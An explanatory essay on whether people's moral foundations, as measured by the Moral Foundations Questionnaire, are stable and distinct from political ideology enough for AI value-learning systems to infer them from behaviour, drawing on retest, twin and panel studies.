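# Are people's moral foundations stable enough to be learned from their behaviour?

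## Moral foundations, political views and learning values from behaviour

Moral foundations theory is the view in social psychology that moral judgments come from a small set of evolved intuitions, originally five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. On this view everyone has all five, but people weight them differently. Researchers in many countries have found that the weights vary with political views.

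Moral foundations theory bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers want machines to infer people's values from their behaviour. A person's moral foundations look like a natural target for this, since a few scores might explain many choices. They are a good target only if the scores are stable over time and measure more than party allegiance.

### The theory

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the five foundations in 2004. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had earlier treated justice as the single root of morality, and Haidt and Joseph wanted a theory that could also explain cultures where duty, rank and holiness are moral matters. They compared the foundations to the tongue's five kinds of taste receptors, which every cuisine has to please even though cuisines differ enormously.

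Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) explain this more fully in *Moral Foundations Theory*. They use "innate" to mean organized in advance of experience, and they reject the idea that innate traits are hardwired. In a metaphor they borrow from the psychologist Gary Marcus, genes write the first draft of the moral mind and experience revises it, mostly in childhood but also, to a lesser extent, in adulthood.

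Graham and colleagues illustrate the idea with an experiment on young rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes. Some of the monkeys watched a video of an adult monkey reacting with fear to a plastic snake, and became afraid of snakes after one viewing. Others saw an adult react with the same fear to plastic flowers, but did not learn to fear them. The monkeys needed experience to become afraid of snakes, but they were prepared to learn that fear in a way they were not for flowers. Graham and colleagues think moral learning works similarly. A girl in a traditional Hindu household who bows to elders throughout her childhood will show deference as an adult without thinking about it. A girl in a secular American household starts with the same authority foundation but may never develop the habit.

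The table gives their account of each foundation, with the grouping that later researchers use.

| Foundation | Ancestral problem | Triggers today | Typical emotions | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters | Compassion, anger at the perpetrator | Individualizing |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Anger, gratitude, guilt | Individualizing |
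| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | Sports teams, nations | Group pride, rage at traitors | Binding |
| Authority | Getting on within hierarchies | Bosses, respected professionals | Respect, fear | Binding |
| Purity | Avoiding infectious disease | Immigration, deviant sexuality | Disgust | Binding |

The individualizing foundations protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment, while the binding foundations hold groups together. Graham and colleagues do not insist on five foundations and mention liberty as a possible sixth. They say their project aims to describe what people treat as moral and leaves open what is right.

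Immigration and sexuality, the present-day triggers for purity, are also issues on which parties campaign, so it can be hard to separate a person's moral reaction from a political stance, even in how the foundation is defined. Nor does an innate first draft shared by everyone imply that the weights adults give each foundation are stable, since those weights differ between people and, according to the theory itself, depend heavily on experience. Someone could accept everything Graham and colleagues claim about evolution and still expect a forty-year-old's concern for loyalty to change over time.

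### How psychologists score the foundations

The standard questionnaire for measuring moral foundations is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), whose usual version has 30 items, six per foundation. Half of the items ask respondents to rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One fairness item is "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others". The other half are statements that respondents agree or disagree with, also from 0 to 5, such as the purity item "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed." A person's score on a foundation is the average over its items. The MFQ therefore measures what people report about their moral thinking, not whether they act on it.

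Moral foundations scores are fairly noisy. Psychologists often gauge reliability (the share of variation in a score that reflects real differences rather than measurement error) by checking how closely the answers to a foundation's items correlate, and they conventionally want a coefficient of at least .70. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) found coefficients of .64 for fairness and .66 for care among 840 people in the United States and India, compared with .78 for authority, .79 for loyalty and .86 for purity. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) cites earlier work in which the coefficient for loyalty was only .24.

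The MFQ also may not measure five separate things. In a sample analysed in *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, authority scores correlated .69 with loyalty and .70 with purity, and care correlated .56 with fairness, while care and authority were almost unrelated at .02. This pattern looks more like two clusters than five separate foundations. Atari and colleagues describe American responses as two disconnected islands, one for each group of foundations, though in Iran the foundations form a single dense network. If a machine tried to learn five separate weights for an American, the data might therefore support only two.

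Atari and colleagues built a revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, to deal with some of these problems, and tested it in 25 populations. It has 36 statements and no relevance items, and respondents rate how well each statement describes them from 1 to 5. The main substantive change is that it splits fairness into equality, which concerns equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which concerns reward in line with merit or contribution. Musa and colleagues place equality with the individualizing foundations and proportionality with the binding ones, and expect the two to lean in opposite political directions. If they do, an egalitarian and a meritocrat could both get a middling fairness score on the old MFQ.

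### The correlation with political ideology

Political ideology here means a person's place between left and right, which most studies measure with a single question. Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, pooled 89 samples, with 33,804 participants from independent studies and another 192,870 from YourMorals.org, a website where volunteers fill in moral questionnaires. They confirmed the familiar pattern that liberals score higher on care and fairness, and conservatives on loyalty, authority and purity. But the website's data inflated these differences, which were about twice as large there as in the independent samples, according to Young (2021) in *Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?*. This is probably because people who seek out such a site care more about politics than most and hold more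 extreme views.

Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, combined 46 studies covering 96,851 people in 91 countries and territories to estimate how strongly moral foundations correlate with conservatism outside the United States. The pooled correlations were −.15 for care, −.24 for fairness, .28 for loyalty, .36 for purity and .39 for authority. He describes these as quite similar to the figures of Kivikangas and colleagues.

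Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 15 per cent for politics and authority and about 2 per cent for politics and care. Political views therefore predict an individual's moral foundations poorly, but a link of this size is large enough for a model trained on data from thousands of people to detect and use.

The link also varies a good deal across countries and groups. Castilla-Estévez found it stronger in individualistic countries and weaker in samples that were more conservative on average. Young reports that conservative women care about harm roughly as much as liberal women do, so men account for liberals' greater overall concern about harm. In a plain-language account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas writes that liberals and conservatives differ less when they are less invested in politics,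 and that uninvested Black and Hispanic liberals and conservatives in the United States did not differ at all.

That last finding fits two explanations about equally well. Politics may produce the moral differences, which would explain why they fade where politics matters little. Or people may choose the party that suits their morals, and those who pay no attention to politics may never have worked out which party that is.

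A correlation between moral foundations and political views at a single moment is compatible with at least four explanations. Foundations may shape politics, as when someone who cares strongly about authority and purity is drawn to conservative parties. Politics may shape foundations, as when someone joins a party over taxes, spends years among its members, and comes to talk and feel about loyalty as they do. Both may happen, each reinforcing the other. Or a common cause, such as a religious upbringing, may produce both the moral outlook and the vote, without either influencing the other.

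Which of these stories is right matters to anyone building a machine to learn values. Suppose the machine has inferred that a woman puts great weight on loyalty, and her party then abandons its nationalist platform. If her foundations shaped her politics, the inference should still hold, and she may well change parties. But her loyalty score may fall if her politics shaped her foundations.

Smith, Alford and colleagues (2017), in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, tested three predictions of the idea that moral foundations underlie ideology: a person's foundations should be fairly stable, changes in them should predict later changes in political views, and they should be at least partly heritable, with genetic differences explaining some of the variation between people. They found little support for any of the three. Other researchers have since examined this result with longer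 and larger studies.

### What "stable" can mean

Psychologists use "stable" to mean several things. For example, three people might answer the loyalty items twice, some years apart, and we can compare two possible results for the second round.

| | First round | Second round, if everyone rises | Second round, if Ana and Chloe trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Ben | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
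| Chloe | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Correlation with first round | | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Rank-order stability is the extent to which people keep their position relative to one another, measured as the correlation between their scores in the two rounds. Mean-level change is the shift in the group's average. If everyone's score rises by one point, rank-order stability is perfect and the mean-level change is one point. When Ana and Chloe trade places, the ranking reverses but the average stays the same, so a researcher who looked only at the average would miss the change.

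Within-person change is a person's movement away from their own usual level. If Ana's usual level is the midpoint of her two scores, then in the case where everyone rises, she is half a point below it in the first round and half a point above it in the second. Ben and Chloe move in the same way, so all three have changed, but the retest correlation of 1.0 does not show it. This matters because retest correlations are the most common evidence for stability, and a machine acting on Ana's behalf needs a measure of how much she cares about loyalty, which her rank relative to Ben and Chloe does not provide.

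Measurement error has the opposite effect, making moral foundations look less stable than they are. If only 64 per cent of the variation in fairness scores reflects real differences between people, the retest correlation would be only about .64 even if people's concern for fairness never changed. A low correlation may therefore reflect real change or just an unreliable questionnaire, and studies that correct for unreliability can reach quite different conclusions from those that do not.

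### Learning values from choices

Value learning means building a system that infers what people value from data about them. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, say the motive is that human values are too intricate to program in advance. They cite three principles from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: the machine's only purpose should be to realize human values, it should start out uncertain about what those values are, and it should learn about them from the choices people make.

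One family of methods is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the system works out how to behave to score well. The inverse method starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. For example, if a nurse keeps staying on, unpaid, with patients who have no visitors, the reward function must count something besides pay, such as the patients' comfort. The system can then use the reward function to work out what the nurse would want in situations where nobody has watched her, which a system that merely copied her could not do.

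A simpler tool handles choices between two options. It is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and developers of AI chatbots commonly fit a version of it to people's judgments about which of two answers is better. In the form that matters here, each option has measurable features and the person has a weight for each feature. The log-odds of choosing A over B (the natural logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B) equal the weighted difference in their features:

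log-odds of A over B = w₁ × (A₁ − B₁) + w₂ × (A₂ − B₂)

Suppose someone has money for one donation. She can give to famine relief abroad, which rates 3 on care and 0 on loyalty, or to a fund for injured members of her old regiment, which rates 1 on care and 3 on loyalty. Her weight on care is 1.0 and her weight on loyalty is 0.5. The log-odds of her choosing famine relief are then 1.0 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 62 per cent. Under the model, she would therefore sometimes choose the regimental fund even though her weights stayed the same. Given many choices between different pairs of options, a learner estimates the weights by finding the values that make those choices most probable.

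If her weight on loyalty then rises to 1.0, the log-odds become 2 − 3 = −1, and she picks famine relief only about 27 per cent of the time. If a learner pooled equal numbers of choices from before and after the change, famine relief would make up about 45 per cent of them. A learner that already knew her weight on care would then estimate her weight on loyalty at about 0.74, which is not the weight she held before or after the change.

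Systems that learn values from behaviour assume fixed weights mostly because a single choice carries so little information. The learner has to combine many choices to estimate anything, and combining them makes sense only if they share a common source. If the weights could change freely from one choice to the next, there would be more unknowns than observations, and any sequence of choices would fit. A more philosophical reason is that people who build such systems tend to think of the reward function as what the person really wants, so they attribute changes in behaviour to changed circumstances or error before they consider that the person's wants have changed.

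The uncertainty Russell recommends does not remove the difficulty, because a system can be uncertain about a quantity and still treat it as fixed. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, describes this problem in systems that learn by Bayesian methods, which revise probabilities with each observation. Every observation, however surprising, shrinks the system's uncertainty, and after enough of them the uncertainty is close to zero and new evidence hardly moves the estimate. A system that had watched the donor for ten years would treat her change of heart as noise for a long time. Delacroix also mentions a remedy, keeping a small amount of uncertainty even after a long period without change, so that the system can still detect one.

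Sarma and colleagues argue that a machine that starts with a roughly accurate picture of what humans care about will need fewer examples, and that a machine already acting in the world will do less damage if it learns quickly. Psychology and neuroscience could supply that picture, but large replication projects had found that many published results in psychology and other fields did not hold up. Sarma and colleagues therefore proposed a joint effort to identify and replicate the findings on which a science of human values rests. Their paper is a short commentary without new data, and it does not discuss moral foundations. Moral foundations theory is still an obvious candidate for the starting picture, because it offers a short list of features and an evolutionary reason to expect them in everyone.

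The correlation between moral foundations and ideology has been replicated in dozens of countries, but that is not enough to show that a value learner should use foundations. Its designer most needs to know whether a person's foundations last, so that weights inferred this year will still apply next year, whether they come before politics, so that the machine learns something deeper than which side the person is on, and whether behaviour reveals them. The MFQ records what people report about themselves, while a machine would see donations, posts and purchases, which can have many motives. Someone might give to a regimental fund out of loyalty, because people in their political circle usually do, or because an old friend asked.

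## Retests and twin studies of moral foundations

Psychologists can check whether moral foundations last by giving the same people the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) twice. In the 2011 paper that introduced the standard MFQ, Jesse Graham and colleagues retested 123 students after an average of 37 days. The correlations between the two rounds ranged from .68 for fairness to .82 for purity. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, lists these figures alongside lower ones from Oliver Curry and colleagues, who retested 137 people (average age 53) after a month. The correlations in that study were .46 for fairness, .51 for care, .59 for authority, .62 for loyalty and .75 for purity.

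The two studies retested people after nearly the same interval, but their results for care and fairness differ by about .2. Both studies are small, and a month is too short to tell whether a machine could rely on someone's foundations for years.

### The Australian retest and Haidt's reply

Smith and colleagues used a longer interval, questioning 370 Australians twice, 18 to 24 months apart. The correlation between the two rounds averaged .33 across the five foundations, and was .72 for political ideology, which they measured with 23 items. Moral foundations that change this much seem unlikely to be what keeps ideology stable.

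Haidt reviewed an earlier version of Smith and colleagues' paper for another journal in 2014, and published his review when the final version came out in 2016. In *Are moral foundations heritable?*, he praises the design and the summary of his theory but objects to the questionnaire. In the first round, around 2008, Smith and colleagues used only ten items, two per foundation. All ten came from the half of the MFQ in which people rate how relevant a consideration is, and Haidt's group had already dropped three of them from the standard version because they did not improve its reliability. In the second round, Smith and colleagues used the MFQ-20, a 20-item version that had since become available.

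Haidt compared the three versions using an old dataset of 28,596 people, mostly American website visitors, who had answered all the relevant items.

| Version | Items per foundation | Average reliability | Average correlation with ideology (ignoring sign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MFQ | 6 | .74 | .45 |
| MFQ-20 | 4 | .71 | .40 |
| Australian first round | 2 | .53 | .29 |

He compares the study to trying to find out which of two mountains is changing shape by having his eight-year-old son draw one twice, two years apart, and photographing the other twice himself. The drawings would differ more than the photographs even if neither mountain had changed shape. He concludes that the data support no inference about the stability of moral foundations.

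That conclusion is stronger than his table supports. If we know how reliable a measure is, we can estimate how much measurement error has lowered the retest correlation.

### Correcting for unreliability

Suppose each score is the sum of a person's true standing and a random error, and the errors in one round are unrelated to the true standings and to the errors in the other round. The errors then add nothing to the covariance between the two rounds, which comes entirely from the true standings. But they do add to the spread of scores within each round. Reliability is the true share of the variance, so the true standard deviation equals the observed one times the square root of the reliability. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, and substituting gives:

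observed correlation = true stability × √(reliability in round 1 × reliability in round 2)

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities therefore gives an estimate of the true stability. The results below apply this correction first to the 2011 students, using the reliabilities Haidt found for the standard MFQ.

| Foundation | Retest after 37 days | Reliability | Estimated true stability |
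|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .71 | .71 | 1.00 |
| Fairness | .68 | .69 | .99 |
| Loyalty | .69 | .70 | .98 |
| Authority | .71 | .75 | .95 |
| Purity | .82 | .85 | .97 |

On these figures, nearly all the change in scores over five weeks was noise in the questionnaire. The reliabilities come from a different and much larger group of people, so the exact values mean little. The lower correlations that Curry and colleagues found would also remain well below 1 after correction for reliability. Still, a raw retest correlation of .7 is about as high as this questionnaire can produce.

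For the Australians, the two reliabilities are .53 and .71, and the square root of their product is .61. Dividing .33 by .61 gives a true stability of about .54. So Haidt is right that the questionnaire made moral foundations look much less stable than they were, but a correlation of .54 over two years would still mean a lot of real change.

A fair comparison has to correct the stability of ideology for measurement error as well. Its observed stability is .72, which would also be its true stability if the ideology scale were perfectly reliable. The true stability would be .80 if the scale's reliability were .90, and .90 if its reliability were .80. The raw gap between ideology and the foundations is .39. On these assumptions, the corrected gap is between .18 and .36, so a little under half of the raw gap remains in the case most favourable to the foundations and nearly all of it in the least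 favourable. Even with a perfectly reliable ideology scale, the gap would close completely only if the ten-item questionnaire had a reliability of about .30, far below the .53 that Haidt found.

The reliability could conceivably have been that low. Haidt reports that less educated respondents find the relevance items confusing, and the visitors to his website were more educated than most people. Some respondents also rate everything as highly relevant, while others stay near the middle of the scale. In a nationally representative American sample, the relevance items for all five foundations, taken together, had an internal consistency coefficient of .89, though they are supposed to measure five different things. Answers to two items can therefore agree closely because the respondent tends to give high ratings, and this habit inflates the usual reliability coefficient. On this argument, the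 fairly high coefficients that Smith and colleagues reported for their short scales are only weak evidence that the scales were reliable.

Smith and colleagues also estimated stability with a latent variable model, which tries to remove measurement error by treating the foundations and ideology as unobserved quantities behind the answers. The estimated paths from the first round to the second were about .5 for the foundations and about .95 for ideology. The simple formula gives a similar figure for the foundations, .54, and would give .95 for ideology if that scale's reliability were about .76. The gap between the foundations and ideology is slightly wider in the latent model than in the raw data because the correction raised the estimate for ideology too.

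However, the model fitted badly. It scored about .55 on the comparative fit index, where researchers usually want at least .90. The index is 0 for a model that does no better than assuming all the items are unrelated, and 1 for a model that reproduces the data perfectly. Much of the misfit comes from the MFQ itself. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) tested the existing models of the questionnaire on 2,271 people and found that none fitted adequately. The fit was good only after they split the three binding foundations into five, for example by separating loyalty to clan from loyalty to country. If a model misdescribes how the items are related, the quantities whose stability it estimates may not correspond to anything real, so the .5 and .95 deserve less trust than their agreement with the formula suggests.

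### Did both rounds measure the same thing?

The correction formula also assumes that both questionnaires measure the same thing, one more noisily than the other. Haidt's table gives a reason to doubt this. If the ten-item version were just a noisier MFQ-20, its average correlation with ideology should fall from .40 to about .35, but it falls to .29. The short version may partly measure something else. If the shortfall means that true scores on the two versions correlate at only about .82, the estimated stability of the foundations rises from .54 to about .66, not far below the uncorrected figure for ideology.

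The correlation with ideology may also have dropped to .29 because the ten-item version is less political than the MFQ-20. The MFQ-20 includes agree-or-disagree statements, which the ten-item version does not. Haidt concedes that many items in the questionnaire capture attitudes built on top of the foundations. If those statements are partly political, they would raise the correlation with ideology without measuring moral foundations any better.

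Smith and colleagues had two answers to the charge that their instrument was to blame. First, they looked only at items with identical wording in both rounds and found an average correlation of .28, lower than before, so the change of questionnaire cannot fully explain the low figure. This answers only half of Haidt's complaint, because repeating a bad item doesn't make it less noisy. If the repeated items were as reliable as the full ten-item version, correcting for measurement error would raise .28 to .53, almost the same as the earlier estimate. They were probably less reliable, because the standard questionnaire was already missing items, which left fewer to repeat. The true figure would then be higher.

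They also responded by checking the short version against longer ones in American data. In the manuscript that Haidt reviewed, scores on the two items for each foundation correlated between .73 and .88 with scores on the four items of the MFQ-20. Haidt points out that the scores had to correlate because the two items were among the four. He filled four columns with random digits and found that the average of the first two correlated at .74 with the average of all four. (The expected value is 1/√2, or about .71.) Meaningless items would therefore produce a correlation near the lower end of the range, so the check shows little about the quality of the short scales.

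Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith gave a better answer in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, using new data from three panels (surveys that return to the same people) in two countries. They report finding no support for the idea that the instrument explained the earlier result, and that political attitudes were again stable over time. They also asked whether politics predicts later moral foundations better than moral foundations predict later politics, which is a separate question from how stable either one is.

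Rehren reanalysed the public data from one of these panels, in which 127 people answered the MFQ three times. The second round took place about two and a half years after the first, and the third about a year after that. He calculated a correlation for each agree-or-disagree item and averaged these correlations within each foundation.

| Foundation | Correlation over 2.5 years | Correlation over 1 year | Answers that changed over 2.5 years | Answers that crossed the midpoint over 2.5 years |
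|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .69 | .81 | 44% | 13% |
| Fairness | .71 | .73 | 46% | 16% |
| Loyalty | .72 | .76 | 48% | 13% |
| Authority | .68 | .81 | 49% | 17% |
| Purity | .73 | .83 | 51% | 20% |

The correlations over two and a half years average .71, more than double the Australian figure over a longer period, even though they are for single items, which are usually noisier than scores that combine several. Moral foundations were roughly as stable in this panel as ideology was among the Australians. This does not overturn the claim that ideology lasts better, because these are different people in a different study, and ideology may have been more stable still in this panel. But it suggests that the .33 reflects the ten-item questionnaire more than moral foundations themselves. The 127 people also all came back for every round, and people who do that may be steadier than those who drop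 out.

Political scientists had a similar dispute about political attitudes. Hatemi and Verhulst (2015), in *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits*, recount that Philip Converse thought the public's attitudes showed very little consistency over time, until Christopher Achen showed that they looked far more coherent after a correction for measurement error. Hatemi and Verhulst themselves followed Australian twins and siblings for about ten years, during which almost half of the adults married or divorced, had children, or changed their job or education. They found that political attitudes were often more stable than the personality traits supposed to cause them. Ideology is therefore an unusually demanding benchmark, and moral foundations could be less stable than ideology but still as stable as many personality traits.

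### Lasting change and passing fluctuation

Many individual answers can change even when the correlation is about .7. Over two and a half years, nearly half of the answers in the panel changed, and about one in six crossed the midpoint of the scale, from agreement with a moral statement to disagreement or the reverse. Purity had the highest correlation and also the most reversals, probably because people differ so widely on it that many can shift by a point or two and still keep roughly the same rank.

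A system that acts for one person has to determine whether such changes last. Suppose a man usually rates the importance of obeying the law at 3 out of 5, but rates it at 4 in the year after a burglary. He might keep the new view until something else alters it, a pattern called active updating. Or he might drift back to 3 as the memory of the burglary fades, as the settled-dispositions model predicts. In 2020, the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey compared the two models and found that many attitudes fluctuate around a settled level, which fits the settled-dispositions model.

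Distinguishing the two models takes a third round of the survey, because the man moves from 3 to 4 over the first two rounds under both. If people fluctuate around a settled level, each round measures that level plus a new disturbance, so the first round should predict the third about as well as it predicts the second. If people keep their changes, the changes accumulate and the correlation falls as the gap between rounds grows. With settled dispositions, a choice from ten years ago is as informative as one from last week, so a learning system should average them. With active updating, the system should give more weight to last week's choice.

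Rehren's figures slightly favour updating, because the correlations are higher over one year than over two and a half, and the confidence intervals for care, authority and purity do not overlap. If the true correlation shrinks by the same proportion every year and each answer also contains some temporary noise, the averages of .79 over one year and .71 over two and a half imply a true correlation of about .93 after one year and about .48 after ten. This is a rough calculation and a long extrapolation from 127 people, and the later pair of rounds may correlate more highly for another reason, such as respondents getting used to the questions.

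Rehren's own question was whether people change their moral judgments for reasons. He argued that a change of mind in response to a good argument should last, so he checked whether people who had changed their answers by the second round kept their new ones in the third, both in this panel and in his own study of life-and-death dilemmas. He also checked whether the people who changed were more open-minded on a standard scale. He concluded that reasons did not easily explain the changes. This fits the settled-dispositions model better than the falling correlations do, although people can acquire a lasting new outlook without being argued into it.

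Haidt's theory allows for either kind of change. In his review, he says that people may become a bit more compassionate after travelling in a poor country, or value authority a bit more after having children, and that their politics need not change in either case.

### Older and younger people

Retest correlations miss shifts that most people share, such as those that parenthood might bring. Researchers can look for these shifts by comparing people of different ages. A 2021 meta-analysis of 239 samples and 492,298 people, by Castilla-Estévez and Blázquez-Rincón, found that older people scored slightly higher on all five foundations. The average correlation with age was .06. Zakharin and Bates (2026) describe this result in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* and report larger age differences on the MFQ-2 among about 830 Americans and 1,659 Britons.

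In their data, the binding foundations together had a standardized association with age of .26 in the United States and .14 in Britain. Loyalty had the strongest association in both countries. Care hardly differed with age, and concern for equality was lower among older people, by .15 in the United States and .09 in Britain. Proportionality was higher among older Americans but did not vary with age in Britain. The older MFQ combines equality and proportionality into a single fairness score, in which such opposite differences could cancel out.

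Zakharin and Bates estimate that an 80-year-old scores .78 standard deviations higher on the binding foundations than an 18-year-old. Spread evenly over 62 years, that is about .013 standard deviations a year. No two-year retest could detect a change that small, and it would not matter for a learning system over that period, though it would over several decades.

All this assumes that the young will come to resemble the old. Zakharin and Bates questioned everyone at a single time, so the 80-year-olds in their samples had grown up in a different era from the 18-year-olds. They suggest that people may come to value stability and authority as they take on jobs and families, and that society as a whole may also be moving towards more care and less purity. If the change in society alone explained the age difference, a woman's own scores might never have moved, and the difference would be evidence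 that values settle early and last.

The distributions of scores also affect how to read retests of the newer questionnaire. Care scores cluster near the top of the scale, averaging about 4 out of 5, while purity scores cluster near the bottom, averaging a little over 2. When almost everyone scores high, people differ so little that small changes in their answers can reorder them and lower the retest correlation. A group whose members all consistently care a great deal could therefore still have a low retest correlation for care.

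### Twin studies

The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals' role in political ideology* reports that Kevin Smith, the first author of the Australian study, had expected moral foundations to be heritable. Smith said that he and his colleagues drove themselves "bonkers looking at the data" without finding much evidence of it.

Twin studies compare identical twins, who have essentially the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same household at the same time. In the simplest version, three things make people differ: genes, the environment that twins share (such as their parents' religion), and everything else. Identical twins resemble each other because of all their genes and the shared environment, and fraternal twins because of half their genes and the shared environment.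 If h is the share of the variation due to genes and c the share due to the common environment, then:

correlation between identical twins = h + c

correlation between fraternal twins = h/2 + c

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves h/2, so heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations. If identical twins correlate .45 on loyalty and fraternal twins .25, heritability is .40, the shared environment accounts for .05, and the remaining .55 comes from everything else, including measurement error.

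The twin method assumes that identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If parents and friends treat identical twins more alike, and this makes their morals more alike, the method will count that effect as genetic. It also assumes that parents are no more similar to each other in the relevant genes than two strangers would be. People often marry those who share their politics and religion, which can make fraternal twins genetically more alike than the method assumes and so make heritability look too low. The simple version of the method further assumes that the effects of genes add up, and that genes and environments act independently. Independence is doubtful for values, since a child who likes order may seek out strict teachers and structured clubs.

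Smith and colleagues found a heritability of about .5 for ideology. None of their estimates for the moral foundations was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals were wide, and measurement error again lowered the estimates for the foundations more than the estimate for ideology. Errors differ between twins, so they count as non-genetic variation, and the heritability of a questionnaire score equals the heritability of the underlying trait times the questionnaire's reliability. If moral foundations were as heritable as ideology, at .5, scores from a questionnaire with a reliability of .53 would have a heritability of only about .27.

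A small twin study can easily miss an effect of that size. Suppose a study had 150 pairs of each kind, with correlations of .3 for identical twins and .2 for fraternal twins. The estimated heritability would be twice the difference, or .2. Doubling the difference also doubles its uncertainty, so the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −.2 to .6. That range includes both zero and values higher than Smith and colleagues found for ideology.

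Later work with more twins found substantial heritability. *Testing heritability of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2022) analysed two twin studies with 2,020 participants in total. It used a model in which genes and environments act on a few broad factors, which in turn influence the scores on the separate foundations. Genetic differences accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in the individualizing factor, 66 per cent in the binding factor, and 40 per cent in a general factor for how much people moralize. These percentages should be higher than the heritability of raw scores, because the model removes much of the measurement error from the factors, so they contradict Smith and colleagues less sharply than they seem to.

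The evidence for five separate inherited foundations was weaker. Zakharin and Bates found genetic influences specific to care, fairness and purity, but none specific to loyalty or authority. They suggest that people may learn to distinguish loyalty from authority, or that the shortened questionnaires in both studies may have been too crude to separate the two. If a system builds in any inherited structure, the evidence supports the two broad groups better than the five foundations.

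Studies with other measures of moral outlook also point to genetic influence. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020) reviewed the published twin studies of human values and found that the significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. *Are moral intuitions heritable?* (2020) reports consistent heritability for answers to moral dilemmas. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* describes a study of Australian twins that measured two sides of utilitarian thinking. Heritability was 58 per cent for the wish to benefit everyone impartially and 42 per cent for the willingness to harm some people for a greater good, and largely different genes influenced each. These later results support the argument in Haidt's review that nearly every aspect of personality is heritable to some degree, so a study finding no heritability for moral foundations was more likely to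 have measured them badly than to have discovered an exception.

### Why heritability does not establish stability

Heritability describes the differences between people at the time of the study, so these results do not show that moral foundations last, even though a person's genes do not change. Adult height is highly heritable, yet everyone grows, and average heights have risen within a few generations. In the same way, everyone in a country could become less concerned with purity over twenty years without any change in the heritability of that concern.

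Heritability does not guarantee that people keep their rank either, because different genes can matter at different ages. Those that incline a teenager to defy authority need not be the ones that incline a parent of three to respect it. If heritability is the same at both ages, and genes and environments act independently, then:

true stability = heritability × genetic overlap + (1 − heritability) × environmental overlap

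Here, genetic overlap is the correlation between the genetic influences at the two ages, and environmental overlap is the same correlation for all other influences. The binding factor has a heritability of .66. With complete genetic overlap, its stability would be .66 if there were no environmental overlap and .83 if environmental overlap were .5. With a genetic overlap of .5 and no environmental overlap, its stability would be .33. A twin study at one age can estimate heritability but neither overlap, which is one reason Zakharin and Bates call for studies that follow twins over time.

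Low heritability wouldn't show that moral foundations are unstable, either. A person's native language, for example, is very stable even though it doesn't depend on genetic differences. If twin studies had found no heritability for moral foundations, people could still have acquired them in childhood and kept them for life. A designer who wants to know whether this year's estimate of someone's concern for loyalty will hold in ten years therefore learns more from measuring the same people repeatedly than from comparing twins at a single age.

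## Panel studies of whether morals or politics change first

Panel surveys can show whether people's morals or their politics change first. If moral foundations shape politics, someone who cares more about loyalty than others with the same political views should become more conservative over the following years. If politics shapes moral foundations, someone who is more conservative than others who care equally about loyalty should come to care about it more. Surveys taken at a single moment cannot show either change, yet most studies of personality and political preferences use them, as Bakker, Lelkes and Malka note in *Reconsidering the Link Between Self-Reported Personality Traits and Political Preferences* (2021).

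### The cross-lagged panel model

The usual tool for detecting such drift is the cross-lagged panel model. It consists of two equations, which predict each second-round score from both first-round scores:

foundation₂ = a × foundation₁ + b × politics₁ + error

politics₂ = c × politics₁ + d × foundation₁ + error

Scores are in standard deviations from the average, and a higher politics score means more conservative. The coefficients a and c describe how well people keep their positions on each measure. The cross-lagged coefficients, b and d, concern which measure changes first. Suppose Dora and Emil have the same loyalty score in the first round, but Dora is one standard deviation more conservative. Then b is how much higher we should expect her loyalty score to be than his in the second round. If two people start with the same politics and one scores a standard deviation higher on loyalty,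 d is how much more conservative we should expect that person to be in the second round.

Each equation has to include the earlier value of the score it predicts. Otherwise, politics would predict later loyalty scores even if nobody had changed, because conservatives already score higher on loyalty.

Interpreting b as the effect of politics on morals requires three further assumptions. The first is that nothing else both accompanies conservatism and raises loyalty later. If Dora attends a church whose sermons praise loyalty, the sermons may raise her score even if her politics has no effect. The second is that the gap between rounds suits the process. A two-year gap would mostly miss an influence that works within a week or only in adolescence. The third is that the scores are free of measurement error, which moral foundations scores are not.

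Smith and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their Australian data. For the binding foundations, the path from ideology to later foundations was .14 and the path from foundations to later ideology was .11. For the individualizing foundations, both paths were close to zero. The differences between the two directions were not statistically significant. These results count against the idea that moral foundations strongly drive adults' politics, but they give hardly any support to the idea that politics drives moral foundations.

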